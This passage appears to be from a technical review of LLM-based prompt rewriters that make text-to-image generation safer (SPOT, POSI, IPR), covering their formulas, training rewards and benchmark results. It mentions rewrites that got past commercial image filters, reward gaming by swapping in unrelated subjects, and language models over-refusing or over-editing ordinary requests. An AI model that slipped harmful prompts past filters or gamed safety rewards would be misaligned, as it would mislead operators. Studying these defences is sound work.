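Their definition of a safe prompt accounts for the generator's randomness. The generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time. If each picture has an unsafety score between 0 and 1, the expected risk of a prompt, u, is the average score over all the pictures the prompt could produce. For example, if nine out of ten pictures of the wounded soldier score 1 and the rest score 0, u is 0.90.

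The operator chooses the highest acceptable risk, τ. The τ-safe set contains every prompt with an expected risk of at most τ. An ideal rewriter would leave prompts in this set unchanged and replace any other prompt with the nearest one in the set. This operation is called a projection. Applying it a second time changes nothing, because the rewritten prompt is already in the set.

Computing this projection exactly is infeasible because measuring the expected risk of a single prompt would require many images, and there are endlessly many prompts to consider. SPOT therefore uses a language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to propose a limited number of rewrites and estimate the risk of each from its text alone. The model answers a multiple-choice question in which A means safe and B means unsafe. The estimated risk is the probability of B divided by the combined probability of A and B, as in ShieldGemma's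 scoring.

SPOT also measures how far each rewrite is from the original. A sentence encoder turns both texts into lists of numbers, and the distance is the angle between them in radians, from 0 for the same direction to π (about 3.14) for opposite directions. Each candidate then receives a score, and the lowest score wins:

J = distance from the original + α × max(0, estimated risk − τ)

The second term is a penalty for exceeding the risk limit, and α sets its size. Lee and colleagues use τ = 0.05 and α = 20. The table applies these settings to three candidates with invented distances and risks.

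| Candidate | Distance | Estimated risk | Penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0 | 0.90 | 20 × 0.85 = 17 | 17 |
| Light edit | 0.35 | 0.20 | 20 × 0.15 = 3 | 3.35 |
| Fuller edit | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.60 |

The fuller edit is chosen, although it is furthest from the user's words. With α = 1, the scores would be 0.85, 0.50 and 0.60, and the light edit would be chosen even though its risk is four times the permitted level.

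At α = 20, safety nearly always takes priority over closeness to the original prompt. The distance is at most 3.14, which equals the penalty for exceeding the risk limit τ by about 0.16. Any candidate within the limit therefore beats every candidate with an estimated risk above about 0.21, however little it resembles the original. Distance mainly decides between candidates that are already within the limit. Reducing their risk further doesn't improve their score, so removing more detail for safety's sake has no benefit under the formula.

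The original prompt is always among the candidates. If its estimated risk is at most 0.05, its J is 0, the lowest possible score, so SPOT keeps it unchanged. SPOT can therefore leave harmless prompts alone without a separate guard, as long as the language model rates them as harmless.

The search takes up to three steps. At each step the model proposes 16 rewrites of the current prompt, and the next step starts from whichever prompt has the lowest J, including the current one. Distance is always measured from the user's original prompt, so it includes changes made in earlier steps. The search stops early once the estimated risk is within the limit.

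Lee and colleagues tested whether SPOT behaves like a projection by running it again on its own rewrites of unsafe prompts. The second pass left 77.85% of them unchanged, and a third pass left 90.56% unchanged. An ideal projection would have changed nothing after the first pass.

### Checking the image and trying again

The generator makes one image from the winning prompt. SafeQwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model trained for safety, then answers the same A-or-B question based on the image and the prompt. SPOT accepts the image if the unsafety score is at most τ. Otherwise, it returns to the user's original prompt and repeats the process with new candidates.

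SPOT takes 1.78 attempts on average. For 3.6% of prompts, it reaches the maximum number of attempts without producing an acceptable image and returns the last one anyway. An operator who wants every delivered image to have passed the check would have to block these requests. The check is extremely strict, so not all of the 3.6% are harmful.

The check rejects many images that the usual detectors, NudeNet and Q16, accept. When Lee and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 1,000 unsafe CoProV2 prompts without rewriting them, only 4.4% of the images passed the check. NudeNet and Q16 flag only about half of the images from prompts like these.

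Retries also give the check more chances to accept an unsafe image. Suppose every attempt at a difficult prompt produces an unsafe image, and the check accepts 5% of such images. A system that stops after one attempt would accept an unsafe image 5% of the time. With up to three attempts, this rises to about 14% if the errors are independent.

Scoring candidates with the image check throughout the search took an average of 1.93 seconds per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Using text scores during the search and the image check only at the end cut this to 0.38 seconds. The text score is a useful but imperfect guide. Of the ten prompts with the lowest text scores in the 1,000-prompt test, nine produced an image that passed.

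Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, object to defences that rely on the text alone, because the text can be a poor guide to the image being generated. Their method checks the generator's rough estimate of the final image at each step. If a forbidden concept appears, it adjusts the encoded prompt and restarts from the same noise. SPOT checks only the finished image, so every rejection wastes a full generation, but it needs no access to the generator's internals.

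### How far the images have to move

Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can make a risky prompt safer without changing what the generator produces. The proof uses total variation, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Let P be the distribution of images that a prompt produced before the intervention, and Q the distribution afterwards. For any set of images A, P(A) and Q(A) are the probabilities that a generated image belongs to that set. Total variation is the largest difference that any choice of A can give:

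TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no images in common. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, the smallest value that no difference exceeds.) The result is that lowering the expected risk from u to τ requires

TV(P, Q) ≥ u − τ

In the simplest case, every image is either safe or unsafe. The set of unsafe images has probability u before the intervention and at most τ afterwards, a difference of at least u − τ. Total variation is the largest such difference over all sets of images, so it is also at least u − τ.

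The same reasoning applies to scores between 0 and 1. For every cut-off t, the probability that an image scores at least t can change by at most the total variation. The average score is the area under the graph of this probability from t = 0 to t = 1, so it can't change by more than the total variation either.

Reducing the soldier prompt's risk from 0.90 to 0.05 therefore requires a total variation of at least 0.85. Even if the generator started from the same noise before and after the rewrite, at least 85% of its images would have to change. A prompt with a risk of 0.05 or less requires no change, so Lee and colleagues argue for intervening only on risky prompts.

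The bound is correct but modest, and the researchers call it "intentionally elementary". It sets a minimum for every safety method but doesn't show whether SPOT comes close to it. Total variation also ignores how similar two images are, so a war photograph with the blood removed and a picture of a kitten both count as different from the original photograph. An operator therefore can't use the bound to work out how much of the user's idea has to be lost.

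Lee and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their experiments and found that, among the methods they tested, those with lower unsafe rates tended to change the generator's images more on COCO captions. These captions are harmless, and the bound requires no change for harmless prompts, so the trend doesn't test the bound. It suggests that many existing methods alter images unnecessarily.

### SPOT beside other rewriters

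The main comparison uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and includes three other rewriters: VALOR, POSI and IPR. POSI is a language model fine-tuned to rewrite unsafe prompts. IPR, from *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), is also trained, but it takes the generated image as input along with the prompt. An image counts as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flags it. Lower is better in every column except CLIP.

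| Method | Unsafe rate, CoProV2 | Unsafe rate, I2P | Unsafe rate, Unsafe Diffusion | FID, COCO | CLIP score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 32.34 | 33.42 |
| VALOR | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 32.61 | 33.28 |
| POSI | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 34.26 | 28.49 |
| IPR | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 37.78 | 30.10 |
| SPOT | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 32.46 | 33.36 |

SPOT has the lowest unsafe rate on all three prompt sets, and its COCO results are almost the same as those of the unprotected generator. VALOR also preserves the COCO images well but lets through far more unsafe images. IPR comes closest to SPOT on safety but degrades harmless images more. Lee and colleagues report that SPOT is 22.4% faster than VALOR and 61.1% faster than IPR. When they disguised the CoProV2 prompts with four known attacks, SPOT's unsafe rate rose from 0.04 to at most 0.06.

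The comparison has two strengths. SPOT was tuned only on CoProV2, so its results on I2P and Unsafe Diffusion come from prompts it was not adjusted for. The detectors that measured the unsafe rate also differ from the model SPOT uses to accept or reject images, so the measured rate does not simply reflect retrying until that model accepted an image.

Lee and colleagues ran every system themselves, including their competitors'. They ran each one only once because of the cost and give no error bars. CoProV2's test set has 8,000 pairs of prompts, so a gap of four percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen. A bigger concern is that they may not have set up the competing systems well.

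Figures from other papers can't settle this. Zhao and colleagues found just 7.3% unsafe images for VALOR on I2P, but they used only the sexual prompts, a slightly older generator and a different detector. Method names can also mislead, since Sakurai and colleagues tested a version of POSI that used GPT-4o-mini without further training in place of POSI's fine-tuned model.

POSI rewrites the prompt once and doesn't check the resulting image, while SPOT can discard a bad image and start again. The table compares complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of SPOT's advantage comes from its formula for choosing rewrites and how much comes from the image check and retries.

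### Asking for cheerful scenes

Another possible explanation for SPOT's low unsafe rates is the instruction that Lee and colleagues give the language model. They tell the model to preserve the main subjects, the number of people, the camera angle, the type of background and the artistic style. But the highest priority is that the prompt must describe a "bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene suitable even for very young children", a rule that explicitly overrides the original atmosphere. Ghosts, demons and haunted settings also count as unsafe.

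Under this instruction, the wounded soldier can't become an exhausted soldier resting against a ruined wall, because that picture is too gloomy, even though it contains no blood. The distance term in J offers little protection, because it can only affect the choice among the rewrites the model proposes, and the model is instructed to make them all cheerful.

The image check applies a similar standard. It accepts images suitable for a children's picture book, with no fear, anger, conflict or suffering, and must reject anything not clearly safe for toddlers. A vision-language model that follows these instructions will reject most war photography, however restrained.

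In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt describes xenophobic graffiti on a wall in a multicultural neighbourhood. After an attack scrambled the wording, SPOT rewrote the prompt to ask for a vibrant mural celebrating diversity. The new picture is safe, but someone illustrating an article about hate crime would get the opposite of what they needed.

The instruction used to build IPR's training data also requires zero tolerance for questionable content, but it has the model change the prompt only if the image is unsafe and keep as much of the creative intent as possible.

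Asking for cheerful scenes would by itself remove a great deal of nudity, violence and horror, even with a much simpler search. Lee and colleagues varied the language model, the sentence encoder and the search settings, but report no test with a more neutral instruction. Their results therefore don't show how much of the effect comes from the projection method and how much from the instruction.

An operator who wants to allow darker pictures could raise τ. The researchers show that this works as a control, since the unsafe rate rises steadily as τ goes from 0.05 to 0.5. But a single threshold puts gloom and gore on the same scale, so raising it enough to admit a sombre war photograph may also admit a bloody one. Rewriting both instructions to permit sadness but forbid visible wounds would be more direct.

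COCO captions mostly describe everyday scenes that already meet the standard, and the instruction for the image check gives a "COCO-style dataset" as an example of safe content. Good scores on these captions show that SPOT leaves ordinary scenes alone, but not how much atmosphere it would remove from a harmless prompt for a funeral, a storm at sea or a Halloween poster.

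## How a rewriting model is trained

An instructed rewriter needs its instruction with every request. A developer can instead train a model to rewrite unsafe prompts by default. POSI and IPR, two of the systems compared with SPOT, were both trained in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples that pair a toxic prompt with a clean version. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own versions and a generator turns them into images. A formula called the reward scores the images, and an algorithm makes the rewrites that led to high scores more likely.

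### Imitating pairs of prompts

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced the earlier system, POSI, in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*. They argued that a large language model used directly as the rewriter works only from the text, so its rewrites can still produce unsafe images, and that training it to take the images into account would be slow. They therefore trained LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo only to write the training examples.

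GPT-3.5 produced the training data for LLaMA, the rewriting model, by following a few handwritten examples to rewrite prompts from I2P. It rejected 171 of the 3,561 prompts, which left 3,390 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. The rejected prompts were presumably among the worst in the set, so LLaMA had fewer examples of the requests that most need rewriting.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an actress in the style of a painting whose title mentions bathing. The prompt has no explicit words, but Wu and colleagues had to blur the resulting image before printing it. Since there was no explicit word to delete, POSI had to add to the prompt to make the image safe. It kept the actress, the painter and the title, and added that the picture shows "a serene moment". The new image was safe.

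The imitation stage minimises a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log p(clean prompt | toxic prompt)

Here p is the probability that LLaMA assigns to GPT-3.5's exact wording, given the toxic prompt. Lowering the loss makes LLaMA more likely to reproduce that wording. The loss does not depend on the image, so if GPT-3.5 had changed "in a pool of blood" to "in a pool of red liquid", LLaMA would have learned to do the same, and the picture would have looked as bloody as before.

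Imitation alone reduced the unsafe rate. Wu and colleagues set aside 300 I2P prompts for testing and made ten images from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The rate fell from 0.49 with the original prompts to 0.38 with the rewrites.

A developer could improve the pairs by checking the images before training. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond the Safety Tax* to train SafePatch, a safety module that attaches to the generator and leaves the prompt unchanged. A language model writes several versions of each unsafe prompt, changing only the phrases that break the policy, and scores them for safety and closeness to the user's intent. The generator makes several images from the best version. Detectors discard unsafe images, a vision-language model discards those that lack the prompt's harmless details, and people review the rest. The same checks would work for a rewriter's training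 pairs, although Meng and colleagues acknowledge that human review is subjective and hard to scale.

### Designing the reward

POSI's second stage brings in the image. In simplified notation, the reward for a rewrite is:

R = 5 × (1 − q) + min(0.31, c) − k × log(p_now / p_before)

The first term measures safety using q, the probability that the image is inappropriate according to the image classifier Q16. The second term uses c, the CLIP similarity between the image and the rewritten prompt, here on its original scale instead of multiplied by 100. Wu and colleagues made ten images from each rewrite and averaged the results, because a single image could be unusually good or bad.

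The last term, called a KL penalty, keeps the model close to what it learned by imitation. It compares the probability the model now gives the rewrite with the probability it gave after the first stage, and k sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model might learn to produce meaningless strings of words that score well.

The cap of 0.31 is slightly above the average similarity for Stable Diffusion on I2P, which is about 0.3. Wu and colleagues added it because higher rewards for similarity made training unstable and left more images unsafe. The cap also makes the similarity term very weak compared with the safety term, which can reach 5. Lowering q by 0.062 raises the reward by 0.31, the most the similarity term can add.

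A bigger weakness is that c compares the image with the rewritten prompt, not with the user's. A rewriter could replace the wounded soldier with a kitten and still score well, as long as the generator drew the kitten. Only the KL penalty discourages this, and only because GPT-3.5's examples kept most of the original subject. After learning to imitate those examples, the model would give a kitten a tiny probability, and the penalty would grow as that probability rose. Wu and colleagues defend using the rewritten prompt, arguing that early rewrites are still close to the originals and that training is more stable this way.

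IPR's reward compares the image with the user's original prompt instead:

R = (1 − q) + w × c₀

Here c₀ is the similarity to the original prompt, and w is its weight. The table compares the two rewards for the wounded soldier, with invented values and w = 1. It leaves out POSI's KL penalty.

| Rewrite | q | Similarity to rewrite | Similarity to original | POSI reward | IPR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
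| Exhausted soldier by a ruined wall | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 4.79 | 1.16 |
| Kitten in a basket | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 5.21 | 1.10 |

The kitten scores higher on POSI's first two terms, while the soldier scores higher on IPR's reward. IPR's reward also has a drawback, because the original prompt asks for blood and a picture that keeps some of it may match that prompt better and score slightly higher on the second term.

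POSI trains on its reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples rewrites, makes the high-scoring ones more likely and limits how much each update can change the model. This stage took only 52 updates on another 842 I2P prompts.

### What POSI's training achieved

Reinforcement learning cut the unsafe rate on the 300 test prompts from 0.38 to 0.24, which was slightly more than half of POSI's total improvement. On 30 template prompts, which insert phrases into fixed sentences and are very likely to produce unsafe images, the full system cut the rate from 0.72 to 0.26.

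Q16 supplied the safety reward and also helped to grade the results, so the model might have learned only to score well on Q16. Wu and colleagues therefore graded the images again with the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier (MHSC), which was not used in training. On this measure, the unsafe rate for the I2P prompts fell from 0.25 to 0.13, almost the same proportional drop as in the first grading. This is good evidence that the images became safer.

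The absolute rates are less informative because NudeNet also flagged exposed bellies and armpits in this test, so a picture of a swimmer could count as unsafe. Meng and colleagues used a narrower list of body parts and found an unsafe rate of 27% for the same unprotected generator on I2P, compared with 49% here. The two tests also used different numbers of prompts, but the gap is still a reason to compare rewriters only within a single test.

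POSI learned only from images made with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but worked nearly as well on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where the unsafe rate on I2P fell from 0.45 to 0.25. The two generators are closely related, so this is a fairly easy test. For a harder test, Wu and colleagues wrote 20 prompts that both DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, a commercial image service, rejected. After rewriting, DALL·E 3 produced images for 18 of them and Midjourney for 19. The rewrites therefore got past the services' filters, but a disguised harmful prompt could do the same. The paper includes images from both services that look safe and keep the harmless parts of the request, but only as examples.

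Adding POSI to an already protected generator did not always help. In a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with extra training to erase unsafe concepts, POSI lowered the unsafe rate on the template prompts from 0.70 to 0.32 but left the rate on I2P unchanged at 0.24.

Sakurai and colleagues tested an untrained GPT-4o-mini in place of POSI, so their results are a poor guide to how the trained system would perform. They state that the original implementation is not publicly available, although Wu and colleagues' paper links to code. Sakurai and colleagues instruct GPT-4o-mini to return harmless prompts unchanged, character for character, and to add no new details, a rule that POSI's "serene moment" would break.

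### Letting the rewriter inspect the image

According to *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, a rewriter that works only from text can write a prompt that looks safe but produces an unsafe image, or change a prompt that was already producing a safe image. The paper's method, IPR, therefore generates an image from the user's own prompt first. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, takes this image and the prompt as input, then answers "keep" or writes a new prompt. If it writes a new prompt, the generator makes another image and the process repeats.

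For the wounded soldier, the first image would probably contain blood, so the model might change the prompt to describe an exhausted soldier by a ruined wall. If the generator then added a red stain to the wall, the model could revise the prompt again. When IPR reaches its limit on revisions, it returns the latest image without inspecting it. With a limit of one revision, the user receives either the first image or a second image that the model has not checked.

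#### The ToxiClean-IT data

ToxiClean-IT is a dataset built to provide training examples that include images. It uses 3,390 toxic prompts from I2P, each paired with an image that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from it. GPT-4.1 received each prompt with its image and either answered "keep" or wrote a safer prompt. Each example contains the original prompt, the image and GPT-4.1's response.

The strict instruction to GPT-4.1 includes an example answer that changes "veins on an arm forming a rose" to "branches on an arm forming a rose", though many people would find the veins harmless. The instruction also leaves no permitted answer for an unsafe prompt with a safe image, because it allows "keep" only if both are safe and a rewrite only if the image is unsafe. It sets a target of about 70 "keep" answers, presumably out of 100. The smaller model is trained on the answers GPT-4.1 gave under these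 rules, so changing the rules later would mean building new data and training again.

The dataset does not include images generated from the rewritten prompts. GPT-4.1 had evidence that the original prompt had failed but no way to check whether its rewrite worked.

#### Training one revision at a time

Reinforcement learning on a whole sequence of revisions would take a lot of compute, because every attempt requires several images. The team instead trained the model on single revisions. The model receives an original prompt and an image and writes one new prompt, and its reward is the new image's reward minus the old image's. This works because the improvements at each step add up to the total improvement. For example, if three successive images have rewards of 0.40, 0.80 and 1.05, the improvements are 0.40 and 0.25, which add up to 0.65.

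The model also earns a fixed bonus of 0.3 if it answers "keep", so it should revise only when it expects to improve the reward by more than 0.3. If similarity stays the same, an image with a Q16 probability of 0.25 isn't worth revising, because even reducing that probability to zero would gain only 0.25. The bonus therefore sets how much risk the model tolerates. The unsafe rate after up to three revisions was 0.13 with a bonus of 0.3 and 0.29 with a bonus of 0.5. With a bonus of 0.1 it was 0.16, even though a smaller bonus should encourage more revision. The team ran each experiment only once, so the difference between 0.13 and 0.16 may be noise.

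The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same input and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. On a single graphics processor, supervised fine-tuning took about 40 minutes and reinforcement learning took just under two hours.

The shortcut has two drawbacks. The model receives only the original prompt and the latest image, not its own earlier rewrites, so it can't identify which of its words led to the red stain on the wall. It also trains only on images made from users' original prompts, but in use it judges images made from its own rewrites. The team found these training images sufficient in practice, and the results improve with further revisions.

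### What the image adds and what it costs

The table gives unsafe rates on the same kinds of test prompts. The detectors are Q16 and NudeNet unless the table lists MHSC. SD stands for Stable Diffusion.

| Test | No rewriting | POSI | IPR, up to one revision | IPR, up to three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, I2P | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| SD 1.4, I2P, graded by MHSC | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
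| SD 1.4, template prompts | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| SD 2.0, I2P | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| SD 2.0, template prompts | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| SD 2.1, I2P | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| SD 2.1, template prompts | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The 0.13 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 is the average of the six categories. The paper prints 0.29 as the overall rate, which must be a mistake because no category is above 0.16.

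IPR has a clear lead on I2P when safety is measured with Q16 and NudeNet. With MHSC, the lead nearly disappears, and IPR does worse than POSI on sexual prompts, with an unsafe rate of 0.27 after one revision compared with 0.19. Some of IPR's advantage may therefore come from fitting Q16's scoring more closely. On template prompts, IPR also loses most or all of its lead when the generator changes. This would be a weakness in a method meant to work with unfamiliar generators, but 30 prompts are too few to be sure.

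Even the clear results can't all be credited to the image. IPR has a newer backbone than POSI, examples from a stronger writer, a different reward and a different training algorithm. Its POSI figures also match those of Wu and colleagues to the last digit, so the team apparently copied them instead of running POSI again. A fairer test would train the same Qwen model with and without the images. Comparing the systems after imitation alone removes the differences in reward and algorithm, and the gap is then small (0.38 for POSI and 0.35 for IPR with one revision). SPOT's evaluation, which ran both complete systems on the same prompts, also favoured IPR.

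The image should be most useful for deciding when to stop revising. About half of the original test prompts produced images that the detectors accepted, so a good rewriter would keep roughly half of the first images. The 3-billion-parameter model kept only 7.9% of the first images, while a 7-billion-parameter version kept 36.8%. By the third revision, the larger model had stopped on 89.0% of prompts, compared with 14.8% for the smaller one.

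The larger model's more restrained rewriting also preserved more of the user's request. The team measured this with BLIP, an image-captioning model that can score how well a picture matches a text. After up to three revisions, images from the 7B version scored 0.239 against the original prompts, compared with 0.212 for the 3B version. POSI scored 0.230. The 7B version had a slightly higher unsafe rate than the 3B version, 0.16 compared with 0.13.

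Each revision requires another image. With a limit of three revisions, the 3B version needs about 3.7 images per request and the 7B version about 2.0, if the published shares of prompts on which the model has stopped at each step are cumulative. POSI needs one. A service that pays mainly for image generation could therefore spend less with the 7B version than with the 3B, even though each call to it costs more.

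### The model that writes the pairs

Both rewriters learned from a stronger language model, so that model's refusals, standards and mistakes could affect the result. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models as writers of prompt pairs for a system that adapts an image generator to each user's tolerance for unsafe content. Each model had to write an explicit prompt for a harmful concept, then replace the harmful part with something neutral while keeping the scene and style.

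Llama Guard 2, a later version of Meta's guard, classified the prompts. The table shows how many of the prompts meant to be unsafe it classified as unsafe, and how much rewriting raised the probability it assigned to "safe". Self-BLEU measures overlap among a writer's own prompts, so a lower score means more variety.

| Writer | Unsafe prompts judged unsafe | Rise in probability of "safe" | Self-BLEU |
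|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.2% | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.5% | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.1% | 0.75 | 0.39 |

Lei and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini, which did best on all three measures. The guard did not flag nearly 18% of Qwen's supposedly unsafe prompts. A rewriter trained on pairs containing such prompts would learn to edit prompts that needed no editing.

By a rough estimate, most of GPT-4.1-mini's lead in the middle column comes from starting with less safe prompts, not from cleaning them better. If each model rewrote its own unsafe prompts, a model that wrote milder ones had less room to improve them. Dividing the rise by the share of prompts judged unsafe roughly adjusts for this, and gives 0.94 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.92 for Claude and 0.91 for Qwen.

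Refusals could explain part of that gap. The instruction for writing unsafe prompts included "Do not refuse", which suggests that Lei and colleagues expected some refusals, and a refusal left in the data would probably count as a safe prompt. GPT-3.5 refused some requests during POSI's data collection, even though its task was to remove harm. Lei and colleagues report no refusal counts, so we can't tell whether Claude and Qwen refused more often or wrote milder prompts.

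It also doesn't show how much the choice of writer matters after training. Lei and colleagues used only GPT-4.1-mini's pairs, and they trained an add-on to the image generator, not a rewriter. Weaker pairs would probably hurt a rewriter most if it were trained only by imitation. Reinforcement learning could make up some of the difference because it scores the images rather than the writer's wording.

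## What the rewriter does with a harmful request

A rewriter doesn't always do what its instruction or training intends. The text it sends to the generator may be fully cleaned, partly cleaned or no safer than what the user typed, and sometimes it isn't an image prompt at all. The safety of the pictures depends on how often each outcome occurs and what the generator draws in each case.

### Six possible outcomes

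The table gives invented examples for the request "a wounded soldier in a pool of blood, war photograph", under a policy that forbids gore but allows war photography.

| Outcome | What the generator receives |
|---|---|
| Clean rewrite | An exhausted soldier resting against a ruined wall, war photograph |
| Partial rewrite | A wounded soldier with a blood-stained bandage, war photograph |
| Copy | The user's prompt, perhaps with the words in another order |
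| Elaboration | The user's prompt with a detailed description of the wound |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with this request." |
| Over-edited prompt | A smiling soldier waving to children at a summer parade |

A rewriter copies a harmful request when it keeps the harmful part, even if it changes other wording. For example, it might add a lens and a time of day, which improve the prompt as photography, but leave in the pool of blood. It elaborates on the request when it makes the harmful part more explicit.

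Whether a rewrite is clean or over-edited depends on the operator's policy. The operator of a children's app might consider the exhausted soldier only a partial rewrite, while the operator of a news archive might consider it over-edited because it removes the wound.

For some requests, a rewrite can't be both harmless and faithful. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the meaning can conflict with the safety limit when the unsafe content is the core of the request. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, a comparison of image generators, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmless versions of obscene prompts by hand for an experiment. One crude sexual request became "some handsome guy is hugging my gf in a cozy way". The couple is still there, but the picture is no longer what the user asked for, and a language model could hardly have kept more of the request.

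### Two kinds of compliance

A rewriter given a harmful request receives two conflicting instructions. The operator instructs it, in the system prompt, to remove harmful content, and the user asks for an image containing that content. Compliance can therefore mean removing the content, as the operator asked, or copying or elaborating on it for the user.

In most chatbot safety tests, a model fails if it complies with a harmful request. A rewriter can comply and still succeed, because accepting the task and returning a clean prompt also counts as compliance. Whether a high compliance rate is good therefore depends on whether it counts clean prompts or fulfilled harmful requests.

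If the rewriter refuses, the user doesn't get the bloody picture, but the operator doesn't get a rewritten prompt either. A model with strict safety training may refuse because it treats the user's prompt as a request to itself, when the operator only wants it to edit the text. GPT-3.5 refused some prompts this way while writing POSI's training examples.

The two instructions can also agree. An operator who uses the language model only for prompt enhancement may tell it to add detail and preserve everything the user described. A model that obeys will keep any blood in the user's description. This is little evidence of whether the model could have removed the blood under a different instruction.

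### When a refusal becomes a prompt

A refusal causes no trouble if the surrounding software recognises it and ends the request, as happened when ChatGPT declined to write a prompt for DALL·E 3. Simpler software may pass the refusal to the image generator as if it were a prompt. The generator then draws something, perhaps the words of the refusal on a sign or a scene unrelated to the request. An image detector finds no nudity or violence, so the test records a safe image.

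This success is misleading because the user gets a useless picture, which lowers the unsafe rate as if the rewriter had cleaned the prompt. If the operator later changes the instruction so that the model refuses less often, the unsafe rate may rise even though the system has become more useful.

Leng and colleagues measured a similar effect in generators, although they did not test refusals. They chose 50 prompts with complex or informal wording from the message board 4chan and made ten images per prompt with each of seven models. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 often failed to interpret the wording and produced black patches, unrecognisable shapes, illegible lettering or the text of the prompt. These failures made up 80.0% of the larger version's images and 66.0% of the faster version's, but no more than 4.5% of any other model's.

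OpenAI's moderation tool labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. Harmless versions of the prompts produced damaged images nearly as often (75.5% and 66.5%), so the unsafe words were not the main cause of the damage. In a separate test with 30 unsafe prompts in Chinese, both versions of Stable Diffusion had an unsafe rate of zero. The detector had labelled the images correctly, but they were damaged or unrelated to the prompts because the models understood Chinese poorly.

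An evaluation can avoid this mistake by counting refusals separately. The rewriter's output is plain text, so a researcher can search it for apologies, have a second model label the results and check a sample by hand. Comparing the images with the users' prompts is less reliable, because an unrelated image and one made from a properly but heavily rewritten prompt can both score low.

### Adding up the outcomes

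The unsafe rate of the whole system follows from the outcomes:

unsafe rate = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × unsafe rate of the generator on the resulting prompt)

Suppose a generator makes unsafe images from 3% of clean prompts, 30% of partly cleaned ones and 50% of copied ones. Rewriter A cleans 95% of harmful prompts, partly cleans 4% and copies 1%. Rewriter B cleans 70%, partly cleans 10% and copies 20%. These numbers are invented and omit the other three outcomes for now.

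| Contribution to the unsafe rate | Rewriter A | Rewriter B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rewrites | 95% × 3% = 2.85% | 70% × 3% = 2.1% |
| Partial rewrites | 4% × 30% = 1.2% | 10% × 30% = 3% |
| Copies | 1% × 50% = 0.5% | 20% × 50% = 10% |
| Total | 4.6% | 15.1% |

Two thirds of the unsafe images with rewriter B come from prompts it copied unchanged, so its developer should first find out why it does this. With rewriter A, more than 60% come from prompts that were already clean. Even with a perfect rewriter, 3% of this generator's images would be unsafe, so A's operator would gain more from a better generator or an image check than from improving the rewriter.

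Now suppose the operator installs a safer generator, with unsafe rates of 1%, 6% and 10% on the same three kinds of prompt. The total unsafe rate falls to 1.3% with rewriter A and 3.3% with rewriter B. Switching from B to A lowers the total by 10.5 percentage points with the first generator but by only 2 with the second. How much safety a rewriter adds therefore depends on how much harm the generator would otherwise have produced.

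Refusals and elaborations can also change the comparison considerably. If rewriter B refused the 20% of prompts that it now copies, the software forwarded those refusals to the first generator, and 1% of them led to unsafe images, B's total would be 5.3%. B would look almost as safe as A, though one request in five would produce a meaningless picture. Elaborations raise the total. If A made 5% of prompts more explicit instead of cleaning them, and 80% of those led to unsafe images, its total would rise from 4.6% to 8.4%.

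The formula is exact only if each unsafe rate is measured on the prompts that ended in that outcome. The few requests that a good rewriter copies may be the most cleverly worded ones, and the generator could turn far more than 50% of them into unsafe images. Prompts labelled clean can also differ between rewriters, because one may remove every suggestion of violence while another removes just enough to pass the guard. Replacing the rewriter can therefore change the generator's unsafe rates, so they need to be measured again.

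### How much harm a strong model leaves

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, tested GPT-5.4 as a rewriter of openly harmful prompts. They took 120 prompts from each of five collections and counted a prompt as unsafe if either Llama Guard or an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model flagged it. Every prompt was unsafe by this measure before rewriting. They then generated images from the rewritten prompts with four open generators and counted an image as unsafe if either NudeNet or LlavaGuard, a vision-language guard, flagged it.

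| Prompt collection | Prompts still unsafe after rewriting | Unsafe images from rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-56K, explicit wording | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| NSFW-56K, implicit wording | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| I2P, disturbing, violent or illegal | 42.5% | 35.4% |
| I2P, sexual | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| Unsafe Lexica-4chan | 20.8% | 28.8% |
| Average | 42.7% | 34.5% |

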